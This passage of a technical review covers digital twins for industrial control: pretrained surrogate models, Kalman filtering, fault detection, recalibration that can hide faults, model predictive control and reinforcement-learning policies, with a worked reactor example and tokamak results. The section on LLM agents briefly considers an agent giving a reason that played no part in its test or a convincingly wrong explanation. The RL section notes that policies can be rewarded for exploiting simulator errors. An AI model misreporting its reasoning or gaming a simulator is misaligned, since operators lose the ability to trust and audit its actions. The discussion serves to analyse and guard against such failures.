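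*Tadpole* (Liu, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, using a separate foundation model for three-dimensional problems. The model, also called Tadpole, was trained to compress and reconstruct single snapshots instead of predicting the next one. A solver generated about 202 terabytes of training data during the run, so it never had to be stored. After adaptation to a turbulent flow along a wall, the best version had a 49% lower error over ten steps than the same network trained from scratch. A smaller adaptation of Tadpole also beat the much larger Walrus on this flow, with an error score of 3.37 against 4.97. Walrus did better in longer rollouts of another turbulent flow, but its pretraining data had included that flow.

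The design of the network can matter as much as pretraining. *AOT-POT* (2026) describes a network that outperformed two pretrained and adapted models on four new tasks when trained from scratch. Pretraining then improved it further. An engineer choosing a model for a plant should therefore compare a pretrained network with a good specialized model as well as with the same network without pretraining.

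### From general physics to one asset

A digital twin has to represent one particular machine, and general knowledge of physics doesn't include that machine's parameters. *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (2025) reports tests of Poseidon on two wave problems. Poseidon's error was 6–9% when the input included the equation's parameters and 21–29% when it did not. In the reactor, the corresponding parameter is the rate at which excess temperature grows, which is 5% a minute. A predictor trained on thousands of other reactors would still need to determine that this reactor's rate is 5% and not 2%.

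Pretrained predictors also accumulate errors in a rollout. In *ARC-STAR*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Poseidon for ten steps on ten flow cases and added learned corrections without changing Poseidon itself. The corrections reduced the velocity error by a factor of at least 36 in every case, but the comparison was with an unadapted Poseidon, and the corrections needed 200 simulated trajectories for each case. The location of the remaining error matters more for safety than the size of the reduction. After a first correction of the whole field, the worst fifth of its area held 38–64% of the remaining error. A reactor forecast with the same pattern could have a small average error and still miss a hot spot.

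Other foundation models learn from sensor series instead of simulated fields. Developers can train them with self-supervised learning, which Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, describe as removing part of the data and training a model to predict it. For a sensor series, that part may be the next hour of readings. This training needs no physical equations or labels, and a plant usually has years of sensor records. After pretraining on many series, the model can forecast a new sensor's output from its recent readings, or engineers can train it further on the plant's own history.

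But a model that forecasts sensor readings well may not predict what an action will do. Suppose the reactor's operators have always added 0.2 points of coolant for each degree above 80 °C, and the excess over 80 °C then falls by 5% a minute in every record. A model trained on these records would correctly forecast that a reactor at 84 °C will cool to 83.8 °C in the next minute. It could make the same forecast with the extra coolant switched off, although the real reactor would then heat up to 84.2 °C. Giving the model the coolant flow as an input wouldn't solve the problem, because the flow in the records always follows the temperature. Engineers would need records in which someone had changed the coolant flow independently of the temperature.

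Weather forecasting shows that learned predictors can work at a large scale. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a learned global model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. Schmude and colleagues note that such models typically learn from about 40 years of data and forecast in six-hour steps. AIFS models only the Earth's atmosphere, so its success does not show that knowledge transfers between unrelated systems. Its forecasts also do not affect the weather, whereas a reactor's controller changes the temperatures that its predictor has to forecast next.

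None of the tests of Poseidon, Walrus and Tadpole described here involved control either. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers commonly benchmark surrogates on their offline accuracy rather than on how much the surrogates improve decisions. A pretrained predictor may be a good starting point when a plant has little data, but engineers still have to test it on the decisions it will inform.

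### What language-model agents do in a twin

Language models are most useful where the work involves a lot of text. Feldkamp and colleagues describe research in which LLMs turn written descriptions into simulation models, so that experts who can't program can build them. An LLM can, for example, identify feedback loops in a description. It could turn the sentence "the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter" into a model in which excess temperature grows. The sentence doesn't give the growth rate, which still has to come from measurements. Feldkamp and colleagues find that research on validating such models and using them in later stages of a simulation study is fragmented.

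Agents can also configure an existing model. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin AI*, cite a system in which several LLM agents set the parameters of process simulations. They place LLMs and agents in the last stage of a twin's development, which they call autonomous management. Chen and colleagues are more cautious and treat agents that turn goals into actions as a topic for future research.

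Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, proposes a detailed design for using agents in data-centre operations. Separate agents propose how to place computing jobs, manage power, control cooling and route optical traffic, and a coordinating layer checks whether their proposals are compatible. A digital twin then simulates the combined action, and only actions that pass this test reach the equipment. If no acceptable action exists, the system describes the conflict to a human operator, who decides which constraint to relax.

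Cruzes restricts the LLM to translating requests and explaining decisions. For example, an operator might ask the system to prepare for expected stress on the power grid at 18:00. This request does not specify which jobs to move, where they may go or how much delay is acceptable. The LLM turns the request into objectives and constraints that conventional software can check.

### One request, step by step

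The invented reactor shows how such a request could go wrong. An operator wants a faster reaction and asks, "How high can we set the temperature if we might lose the extra coolant for ten minutes?" The reactor must stay below its 92 °C operating limit throughout.

| Step | In the example | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent interprets the question | It looks for the highest safe setpoint | It assumes that the coolant fails for one minute |
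| The agent searches the plant's documents | It finds the 92 °C operating limit | It uses the 95 °C trip temperature instead |
| The agent calls the twin | It requests ten one-minute steps from 89 °C with no extra coolant | It sends an out-of-date model setting |
| The twin runs the test | It forecasts a final temperature of 90.97 °C | The surrogate underestimates self-heating |
| The agent replies | It proposes 89 °C and gives its reasons | It gives a reason that played no part in the test |
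| The operator decides | The operator enters the new setpoint | The operator trusts a fluent explanation |

The proposed setpoint is unsafe even if the agent makes no mistake. Without extra coolant, the real reactor would pass the operating limit in the sixth minute and be at 94.66 °C after ten minutes, about a third of a degree below the trip. The highest setpoint that meets the operator's condition is about 87.3 °C, but the surrogate's estimate is about 89.8 °C.

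Simulating a proposal catches some errors but not others. If the agent mistook the trip temperature for the operating limit, the surrogate would allow a setpoint of up to 92.3 °C. Software with the correct limit built in would reject 92.3 °C, but it would accept 89 °C because the forecast it checks contains the surrogate's error. Cruzes recognises this weakness and lists model drift, a growing mismatch between the twin and the equipment, among the main failure modes of agent-run control.

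### Two feedback paths

Cruzes proposes two feedback paths after each action. Feedback A sends the measured results to the monitoring layer, which updates the system's estimated state and checks whether the action worked. Feedback B sends the difference between the predicted and measured results only to the twin, so engineers or software can detect drift and recalibrate the model.

Suppose the operator accepts 89 °C and the lower-level controller holds the reactor there. Feedback A shows success because the temperature is on target. Holding that temperature takes 0.9 points of extra coolant, but the surrogate calculates that 0.36 should be enough. With 0.9 points, it forecasts 88.73 °C for the next minute, but the thermometer reads 89.00 °C. Feedback B therefore contains a persistent gap of 0.27 °C, which could reveal the error before the coolant fails. Merging both signals into a single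 report on whether the reactor had reached its target could hide this warning.

An agent might help explain the gap by searching maintenance records and manuals. It might conclude, plausibly but wrongly, that a partly blocked coolant line is delivering less cooling than it should. If each point of coolant lowered the temperature by 0.2 °C instead of 0.5 °C, the surrogate's 2% self-heating would also require 0.9 points of coolant at 89 °C. Both explanations predict the same coolant flow at every steady temperature.

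To tell them apart, an operator could briefly add one more point of coolant. The temperature would fall by 0.5 °C in the next minute if the line were clear and by 0.2 °C if it were blocked. An agent that proposed this test would be more useful than one that confidently recommended cleaning the line. Acting on the wrong diagnosis would also leave the 2% self-heating rate in the model, so the twin would keep underestimating the danger of losing coolant.

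### How much authority should an agent have?

The best argument for agents is their flexibility. Engineers can write a dedicated program for a question that comes up every day, but not for every unusual combination of equipment, weather and maintenance. An agent can combine a manual, a work order and a simulation to answer a question that nobody anticipated. It can also explain the result to an operator who doesn't know how to run the simulator. Cruzes argues that such explanations make automated decisions auditable, because operators can check them against the plant's policy.

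The system's explanation, however, is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. An LLM generates likely text, so its explanation can sound convincing even when the setpoint or the stated reason is wrong. A log of the documents, tool inputs and simulation results would be better evidence for an audit, and the explanation could guide auditors through it. In the reactor example, the log would show that the proposal depended on a self-heating rate of 2%, which an engineer could compare with recent measurements.

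An LLM can also give different answers to the same question, and small error rates add up over a long task. If each of five steps independently succeeded 98% of the time, the whole request would succeed only about 90% of the time. Repeated calls also take time, and six calls of ten seconds each would use up the whole minute between the reactor's control actions. This delay would hardly matter for a setpoint that changes once a shift, but it would make the agent too slow to move the coolant valve every minute.

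For these reasons, Cruzes keeps the LLM advisory even in a design that automates much of the control. His paper is a tutorial rather than a trial, and it compares manual, rule-based and agent-run control only qualitatively, so it supports the design's logic better than any claim about its reliability. To justify giving the agent more authority, a trial would have to record how often the agent's proposals were wrong and how many of the wrong ones passed the simulated test. The trial would need to score proposals using independent measurements or a better model of the plant, because scoring with the same surrogate would count the 89 °C setpoint as a success.

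## How does the twin stay in step with the physical system and detect faults?

When a twin's forecast differs from a measurement, the cause may be sensor noise, an error in the model or a fault in the equipment. The twin can use the difference to correct its estimate of the current state, raise an alarm or adjust its model. These uses can conflict, because if the twin adjusts its model to remove a difference caused by a fault, that difference can no longer trigger an alarm.

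### Combining a forecast with a measurement

The standard method of state estimation is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It works out how much weight to give the forecast and the measurement from how uncertain each one is. Chamoin, Benady and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Structural Health Monitoring with Real-Time Data Assimilation and Hybrid Twins*, set it out as a prediction followed by a correction. For a single quantity, such as the temperature of the invented reactor, the correction is

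K = P / (P + R)

estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)

variance of the estimate = (1 − K) × P

P is the variance of the forecast (the square of its standard deviation), and R is the variance of the thermometer's error. K is the gain, the fraction of the gap between forecast and reading that the filter closes when it updates its estimate.

Suppose the twin estimated x = 4 a minute ago, with no extra coolant flowing. The surrogate forecasts x = 4.08, with a variance of 0.25, and the thermometer reads x = 4.60, with a variance of 0.16. The gain is 0.25/0.41 = 0.61, so the new estimate is 4.08 + 0.61 × 0.52 = 4.40, or 84.40 °C. Its variance is 0.10, so its standard deviation is 0.31 °C, which makes it more certain than either the forecast (0.50 °C) or the thermometer (0.40 °C) alone.

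To predict the next minute, the filter multiplies the variance by 1.02² and adds an allowance for errors in the model. With an allowance of 0.15, the forecast variance returns to about 0.25. Engineers have to choose this allowance, and a poor choice can be dangerous. With no allowance, the gain would eventually fall to about 0.04, and the thermometer readings would barely change the estimate. If the real reactor stayed at 84 °C with 0.4 points of extra coolant, this filter would eventually report 78.1 °C, while a filter with a gain of 0.61 would report 83.9 °C.

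### Ensemble and learned filters

When a model has many variables, P becomes a matrix that also records how their errors vary together. A reading at one point can then correct the estimate at another point that has no sensor. But a model with 10,000 temperatures needs a matrix with 100 million entries, and the standard formulas assume the model is linear.

An ensemble Kalman filter avoids both problems by running perhaps 50 copies of the model from slightly different states and measuring how far their forecasts spread. A fast surrogate lets the copies run quickly. However, with so few copies, distant points can appear correlated by chance, so a reading at one end of a vessel may wrongly change the estimate at the other. The spread also doesn't reflect errors that all the copies share. Fifty copies of the reactor's surrogate, for example, would all underestimate the reactor's self-heating.

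Engineers can also train a neural network to supply the gain. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) describes KalmanNet, which keeps the filter's cycle of prediction and correction but gets the gain from a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier steps. This helps when engineers know the system's behaviour only approximately. Training compares the network's estimates with the true states, which engineers may know only in a simulation or from better instruments.

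The original KalmanNet does not calculate the variance of its estimates, so an operator can't tell whether a gap of 0.52 °C is normal or a sign of trouble. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) treats this as a serious omission and adds an estimate of the error.

Other networks estimate an unmeasured quantity directly from the available readings. Chen and colleagues cite one that estimates the temperatures inside a power-cable joint from the current, the air temperature and the rate of heat loss. Engineers can't install sensors at those points, so the estimate is valuable but hard to check during operation.

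### From a gap to a diagnosis

The filter's variances show how large a gap between forecast and reading to expect from a healthy system. In the reactor, this gap has a variance of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, or a standard deviation of 0.64 °C. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off at 1.92 °C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of readings from a healthy reactor would set it off, or about four false alarms a day at one reading a minute.

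Averaging recent gaps makes smaller faults detectable. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) might combine 90% of its previous value with 10% of the newest gap. In a healthy reactor, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.15 °C, so the alarm limit falls to 0.44 °C. A fault that added 0.8 °C to every gap would trigger this alarm after about eight minutes, compared with about 25 minutes for the alarm on single readings.

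The speed and reliability of fault detection also depend on the sensor. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) reports EWMA charts for three sensor channels on one test bearing. One channel revealed the fault after 0.75 seconds and another after 3.25 seconds, while the third raised three false alarms before there was any fault.

Engineers locate a fault by comparing the gaps between forecasts and readings at several sensors. Suppose the reactor also had a thermometer at the coolant outlet. If deposits had fouled the cooling surfaces, the reactor would be hotter than forecast and the outlet cooler, because less heat would reach the coolant. If the coolant line were blocked, both would be hotter than forecast, because less coolant would carry the heat away. A fault in the reactor's thermometer could produce a gap there but none at the outlet.

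*Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) automates this reasoning for a closed water loop. A threshold detects the fault, a decision tree locates it, a regression model estimates its size and a second threshold checks the diagnosis. The method was accurate on single faults, but the researchers had not yet tested it on noisy data, simultaneous faults or the physical loop. *Automatic Identification and Quantification of Simultaneous Faults through Digital Twin Fault Inference*, from the Electric Power Research Institute, covers tools for finding simultaneous faults in the steam cycles of nuclear plants. It lists false alarms and missed faults among the risks.

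Simulated tests can make faults look easier to detect than they are. *SPECTRA* (2026) reports gaps that were often several orders of magnitude larger for damaged buildings than for healthy ones. The paper calls these figures optimistic because the twin had the exact mass, damping and stiffness of each simulated building.

Even when detection works, the cause may be unclear at first. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) reports a simulation in which the system detected 91–100% of events, depending on the cause, with 0.027 false alarms a day. When the alarm went off, the system correctly identified only 42% of cyberattacks, because the early evidence resembled an ordinary fault. Acting on the most likely cause cost about twice as much as escalating every alarm. Combining human review with a six-hour wait cost the least, but that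 wait would be far too long for a reactor that can reach its trip within half an hour.

### Estimating remaining life

A twin can estimate remaining life by tracking a measure of wear and projecting it forward to a limit. Suppose an extra point of coolant lowers the reactor's temperature by 0.50 °C when the cooling surfaces are clean, and fouling reduces this effect by 0.002 °C a day. On day 100 the effect is 0.30 °C. If engineers have to clean the surfaces when the effect reaches 0.20 °C, they have 50 days left. If they know only that the daily loss is between 0.0015 and 0.0025 °C, the estimate ranges from 40 to 67 days.

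Published warning times can depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-examines a median warning time of 190 minutes for PRONOSTIA, a set of laboratory bearings run until they failed. The original analysis had used the first 20% of each bearing's life to define normal behaviour, and alarms tended to come soon afterwards. Longer-lived bearings therefore appeared to get longer warnings, and an operator could not have known when the 20% ended until the bearing failed. With a fixed normal period, the learned detector gave a successful warning for six of nine bearings, with a median of 1.5 minutes, while a classical method succeeded for all nine, with a median of 74 minutes.

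### A field study and the problem of rare faults

Some of the best recent field evidence comes from district heating. In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) published records from 93 substations, which transfer heat from a city's pipes to its buildings. They trained a network to reconstruct normal readings and treated a large reconstruction error as an anomaly. The network is a model of normal behaviour, not a full twin, but it uses the gap between expected and measured readings in the same way. A counter rose by one for each anomalous ten-minute reading and fell by one for each normal one, so a brief disturbance did not raise an alarm.

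The version that Roelofs and colleagues judged best detected 60% of 55 faults an average of 3.9 days before customers reported them, and 92% of its alarms were correct. It detected 69% of the faults in one manufacturer's substations and 42% in the other's. The researchers tuned the network without a separate test set, which may have inflated the results.

The network could point to a symptom instead of the cause. When a storage tank's charging pump failed, a diagnostic method that ranks sensor readings by importance assigned 55% of the total to the tank's upper temperature, so an engineer would still have had to work out why the tank was cold.

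As Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge, 92% overstates the precision an operator would see, because they tested nearly as many faults as normal weeks. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of cases that contain a fault, TPR is the share of faults that the detector catches and FPR is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm. The published figures imply about three false alarms in 65 normal weeks, an FPR of 4.6%. The substations averaged 1.5 incident reports a year, so about 2.9% of weeks contained one. With p at 2.9% and a TPR of 60%, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) falls from 92% to about 28%.

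This estimate is rough because there were only three false alarms. The true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 65%. Some of those alarms may also have flagged real faults that wasted energy without making a customer uncomfortable.

Precision falls as faults become rarer. Suppose the reactor has a serious cooling fault on one day in 1,000. A detector that catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days would produce about ten false alarms for every real one. To make even half the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. Operators who see mostly false alarms may also stop responding to real ones.

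Predictions of remaining life have the same problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports that a network caught 24 of 25 benchmark engines that needed maintenance and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 75. This gives a precision of 89%. In a fleet where one engine in 100 needed maintenance, the same error rates would give a precision of about 20%.

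### Detecting drift and recalibrating

A twin can also raise false alarms because its model is out of date. *Darpan* (2026) tests this with a twin of linked computers whose processing and network speeds changed without warning. A model that never changed had an average error of 79.1%. Estimating performance from the last eight runs reduced the error to 23.9%, and Darpan's continuous recalibration reduced it to 20.3%. Simple updating therefore provided most of the benefit, and Darpan's more elaborate method added little.

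Chen and colleagues divide drift detectors into three groups:

- **Error-based detectors** track forecast errors with tools such as the EWMA. They are cheap, but they react only after the forecasts have become worse.
- **Distribution-based detectors** compare recent data with an earlier reference period. They can react sooner, but a reactor that has moved from 80 to 84 °C may still fit its model perfectly well.
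- **Model-based detectors** measure how strongly new data would push each of the model's parameters away from its current value. This can show which part of the model no longer fits.

A twin can be recalibrated by treating an uncertain parameter as part of the state, so that the Kalman filter estimates it together with the other state variables. Suppose the twin's estimate of how much one point of coolant cools the reactor is 0.50 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. With 4 extra points flowing, a reading 0.52 °C above the forecast would lower this estimate to about 0.488 °C and raise the estimated temperature. With no extra coolant flowing, the same gap would give no information about the coolant's effect, which is one reason data from normal operation may not be enough to identify a model.

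Some systems can't run safely unless their twin is recalibrated. Chamoin and colleagues describe tests in which hydraulic actuators shake a concrete building to imitate an earthquake. Damage lowers the building's natural frequency, and the controller needs the current frequency to keep the test stable. The twin therefore has to update the frequency, which also serves as a measure of the damage.

A recalibrated model may be accurate only near the current operating conditions. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that adaptive control can favour such a model, because the controller needs accuracy only under those conditions. A reactor model refitted to a month of readings near 80 °C might forecast the next month well but be less accurate at 92 °C than it was before the refit.

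### How recalibration can hide a fault

*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) points out that engineers compare a twin with its physical system both to validate the twin and to detect faults. They treat a mismatch as evidence of a model error during validation, but as evidence of an equipment fault during fault detection. Automatic recalibration always treats it as a model error.

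The fouling reactor shows the danger. Suppose engineers have corrected the surrogate's self-heating rate, so the twin matches the clean reactor exactly. Each day, fouling reduces the effect of an extra point of coolant by 0.002 °C, and the twin refits itself to match. With 4 extra points flowing, the gap between twin and reactor never exceeds 0.008 °C, far too small to trigger an alarm. By day 225, each point lowers the temperature by only 0.05 °C. The controller's largest option, 8 extra points, then removes 0.4 °C a minute, exactly what self-heating adds at 88 °C. Above 88 °C, that flow could no longer stop the reactor from heating up.

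The twin's forecasts would have been accurate throughout. The evidence of fouling would still exist, but in the history of a parameter instead of in the gap that triggers the alarm. Engineers can recover the warning in several ways:

| Remedy | Effect in the fouling reactor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on parameter changes | A 10% limit stops the refitting on day 25, and the gap starts to grow | Forecasts become less accurate until someone acts |
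| Frozen reference model | With 4 extra points, its one-minute forecast is 0.8 °C too low by day 100 | Harmless changes, such as a new raw material, also create a gap |
| Separate sensors | Meters on the coolant line show less heat leaving at the same flow | They add cost, can drift themselves and cover only the faults that engineers expected |
| Review of each update | An engineer looks for a physical reason for the new value | Small daily changes look harmless one at a time |

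A limit on parameter changes works only if it applies to the total change since the last inspection. Fouling that advances by 0.002 °C a day would never trigger a limit of 0.01 °C on each day's change. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Digital Twins with Context-Aware, Physics-Guided Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a related check that pauses calibration when the twin cannot represent the physical factors involved. This could keep a twin from changing the wrong parameter, but it would not catch the fouling in this example, because there the twin changes the right one.

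A frozen reference is probably the cheapest remedy, because it uses the existing sensors and needs only a second copy of the model. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence against cyberattacks on industrial control systems, includes a similar check. The check compares the measured rate of change with fixed nominal rates without using the twin, so recalibrating the twin can't hide a mismatch. *BALLAST* did not test how this check behaves as real equipment wears. Normal wear could set off the alarm repeatedly, and each time engineers reset the reference, they could accept a fault as normal.

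When a sensor is wrong, only separate sensors help much. If the reactor's thermometer slowly drifted until it read 3 °C too low, the live twin and the frozen copy would both receive the false reading, and a slow enough drift could leave little or no gap in either. Comparing the reading with that of a second thermometer of a different type would show the disagreement directly.

Automatic review can also miss the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which a live model informs decisions while an idle copy receives the updates. The idle copy replaces the live model only after passing a test on new data. Any updated twin needs some kind of revalidation, and this test protects the plant from a bad update. But the refitted reactor model would pass, because it predicts the fouled reactor better. A reviewer would also need to see the total change since the last cleaning and have the authority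 to order an inspection instead of approving the update.

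## How do the twin's predictions become control actions, and what has this achieved?

The twin's forecasts affect the physical system only when a person or program turns them into commands. Automated twins mostly do this in one of two ways. With model predictive control (MPC), a program searches for the best plan at every step while the plant runs. With a trained policy, most of the searching happens beforehand in simulation, and the plant's computer only evaluates the resulting rule.

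### Model predictive control

An MPC controller combines an objective, a model, a set of constraints and a horizon, which is the number of steps it looks ahead. Suppose the operators of the invented reactor want to hold it at 83 °C, or x = 3. In the general form that Chen and colleagues give, the controller looks for the coolant flows u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ that minimise

(x₁ − 3)² + … + (xₙ − 3)² + λ(u₀² + … + uₙ₋₁²)

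while satisfying, at every step,

x(next) = 1.02x − 0.5u, x ≤ 12, 0 ≤ u ≤ 8

The terms in x penalise distance from the target, the terms in u penalise coolant use, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. With a one-minute horizon and λ = 0, a controller starting from 84 °C adds 2.16 points of coolant. With λ = 0.05, it adds only 1.80 points, which leaves the forecast temperature at 83.18 °C.

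The horizon must be long enough to include the consequences that matter. If the plant is due to lose its extra coolant for ten minutes, a controller with a one-minute horizon would not account for the loss until it was too late to prepare. With a 15-minute horizon, it could cool the reactor in advance.

After applying the first minute's flow, the controller takes the new state estimate, moves the horizon forward by one step and searches again.

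The National Academies point out that a surrogate used in these searches has to be accurate across the available decisions as well as the system's states. Many search methods also need gradients, which measure how much each predicted temperature would change if a given coolant flow changed slightly. The Academies consider gradients practically impossible to obtain from some older simulation codes by the usual methods. Neural surrogates usually provide gradients with little extra computation, which is another reason to use these surrogates in MPC.

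### How much model error can replanning absorb?

The simplest version of the reactor's controller has a one-minute horizon and λ = 0. From x = 4, the surrogate forecasts 4.08 without extra coolant, so reaching 3 takes 1.08/0.5 = 2.16 points. The real reactor heats itself faster and ends the minute at

1.05 × 4 − 0.5 × 2.16 = 3.12

The controller then plans again from the measured 3.12. Each minute the real reactor follows

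x(next) = 1.05x − (1.02x − 3) = 3 + 0.03x

and the temperature settles at x = 3/0.97 = 3.09, or 83.09 °C, after about two minutes.

Most of this accuracy comes from replanning. If the controller planned only once, at the start, and used no later temperature readings, it would add 2.16 points in the first minute and 0.12 points in every later minute. This would hold the surrogate at exactly 83 °C, but the real reactor would be at 84.18 °C after ten minutes and would pass its 92 °C operating limit in the 37th minute.

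Engineers can remove the remaining 0.09 °C by adding the latest gap between forecast and measurement to the next forecast. The temperature then settles at 83.00 °C, although the surrogate is still wrong. Like automatic recalibration, this correction can hide the mismatch from operators, so engineers should record the size of the correction.

Replanning corrects errors less reliably if the model underestimates how strongly the control action works. If each point of coolant cooled the reactor by more than about 1 °C instead of the modelled 0.5 °C, each correction would overshoot the target by more than the error it was meant to remove. The temperature would keep swinging above and below 83 °C.

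Small errors also matter more near a limit than near a target. Suppose the reactor is at 91.9 °C, its limit is 92 °C, and the controller is trying to save coolant. The surrogate predicts that 0.28 points are enough to stay at 92 °C, but the real reactor would reach 92.36 °C and violate the limit.

Robust MPC guards against this by planning for every error within a stated bound. Below the operating limit, the surrogate's one-minute error is at most 0.36 °C, so a robust controller would keep its forecasts below 91.64 °C. Starting from 91.9 °C, it would add 1.00 point, and the real temperature would end just under 92 °C. Possible errors accumulate over a longer horizon. One remedy is tube-based MPC, which plans a central path and uses feedback to keep the real system within a bounded region around it.

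Stochastic MPC instead allows a small probability of breaking a limit. If the forecast errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 °C, a 1% risk would require a margin of 0.35 °C. A reactor that ran at this margin all day would exceed its limit about 14 times. Chen and colleagues note that both methods depend on how well engineers model the uncertainty. For example, a robust controller designed for errors of up to 0.1 °C would still let this reactor pass 92 °C.

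### Training a policy inside the twin

To train a policy for the reactor by reinforcement learning, engineers start each simulated run at a random temperature. The policy chooses a coolant flow, with some randomness so that it tries new actions, and the surrogate returns the next temperature. A reward function scores the result, for example by −(x(next) − 3)². A run that passes 92 °C ends early with a large penalty.

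Many algorithms also learn a value function v, which estimates the total future reward from each state. For a system without randomness, the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(x) = max over u of [reward(x, u) + γ v(x(next))]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9 per minute, a reward ten minutes away counts 35% as much as an immediate one. A low discount factor can therefore cause the same problem as a short horizon in MPC.

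For this reactor, the best policy that training on the surrogate could find is simple enough to write down:

- Below x = 2.94, add no coolant.
- Between 2.94 and 6.86, add 2.04x − 6 points.
- Above 6.86, add the maximum of 8 points.

These commands match those of the one-minute MPC controller, so the policy also settles at 83.09 °C. When the model and constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, engineers can derive such a table without any learning, using a method called explicit MPC. For larger problems, they can run a slow optimiser offline on many states and train a neural network to copy its answers. Chen and colleagues stress that these states should cover those the plant will visit in operation, including after a disturbance.

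The two methods respond differently when the twin changes. If engineers corrected the surrogate's factor from 1.02 to 1.05, MPC would use the new value at its next step and reach 83.00 °C. The stored policy would keep settling at 83.09 °C until someone retrained it. Chen and colleagues list combining trained policies with adaptive twins as an open research problem.

| | MPC | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
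| Computation while the plant runs | An optimisation at every step, often with many forecasts | One evaluation of a fixed function |
| Treatment of limits | The optimiser rejects plans whose forecasts break them | Penalties and early endings during training discourage breaking them |
| What engineers can inspect | The objective, the limits, the predicted path and the limits that shaped the plan | The reward, the training conditions and the commands given in tests |
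| Effect of a model update | Immediate | None until retraining |
| Characteristic difficulty | The search may find no acceptable plan, or none in time | An unfamiliar state still produces a command |

An engineer can compare a plan's predicted path with what happened a few minutes later, whereas a policy that outputs only a valve position provides no predicted path to check. Being able to inspect a plan doesn't make it safe, though, since the predicted path contains the model's errors.

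The National Academies consider methods for deterministic problems, such as MPC, mature, but still see difficulties in optimising under uncertainty at the scale of a digital twin. They also report a gap in reinforcement learning between theoretical guarantees, which hold in simplified settings, and the methods that work in practice. Training can also reward a policy for exploiting errors in the simulator.

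Liu and David describe varying the simulator's parameters at random and also training the policy against an adversary, a second program that learns which disturbances harm the policy most. For the reactor, the adversary might learn to cut the coolant just as the temperature peaks. They also cite a kitchen robot whose error detector stops it from acting in unfamiliar states.

### Shaping a fusion plasma

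The most detailed published evidence for policies trained in simulation comes from tokamaks, ring-shaped fusion research machines that confine a very hot gas, or plasma, with magnetic fields. A plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so the controller has little time to search for a plan. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, tested a neural-network policy on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The policy read 34 magnetic-flux loops, 38 field probes and the currents in the coils, and it set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The calculation had to fit within 50 microseconds of each cycle.

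The researchers trained the policy against a physics simulator of the plasma and its coils. They generally used 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, and training took one to three days. They modelled the delays and noise of the real sensors, and varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile within ranges taken from earlier experiments. During training, a larger network estimated the value of each action, but only the small policy network had to run on the machine.

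The simulator did not model every hardware fault. For example, if the requested voltage was too low when a coil's current changed direction, the power supply could stick at zero current for some time. For the affected experiments, the researchers penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero.

In the basic test, the policy raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically and then reduced the current. Between 0.1 and 1.0 seconds, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.62 kA in current and 0.75 cm in the position of the plasma's edge, within the researchers' targets of 5 kA and 2 cm. The policy ran on the machine without further tuning. Other policies produced more complex shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

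These results show that a policy can transfer from a simulator to a difficult physical system. They are weaker evidence that the policy outperforms a conventional controller, because the researchers mostly measured errors against targets rather than comparing them with another controller's errors on the same task. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could probably also have stabilised the two plasmas, though with much more engineering work. They also found small, persistent errors in some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation.

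A traditional controller formed the plasma, then handed over at a preset time to the policy, which commanded the coils directly. The policy had learned limits on quantities such as coil current from simulated runs that ended when it broke them. The test lasted about a second, too short for a person to judge a command and override it, so any protection during it had to be automatic.

The simulator also played no part in live control. Researchers used past experiments to set its starting states and parameter ranges, but it did not track the plasma's state while the policy was running. The experiment therefore demonstrates policy training in a simulator rather than control with a continuously updated twin.

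Other groups have since used learned controllers on more machines. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations of magnetic control by reinforcement learning on DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U as well as TCV. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports a narrower use of learning in an experiment on MAST Upgrade in Britain, where neural networks supply "virtual circuits", combinations of coil currents that each change one feature of the plasma's shape.

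Researchers seem to have applied MPC to this task later. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper whose title claims the first experimental demonstration of plasma shape control in a tokamak through MPC. One likely reason for the delay is the short time available for each calculation.

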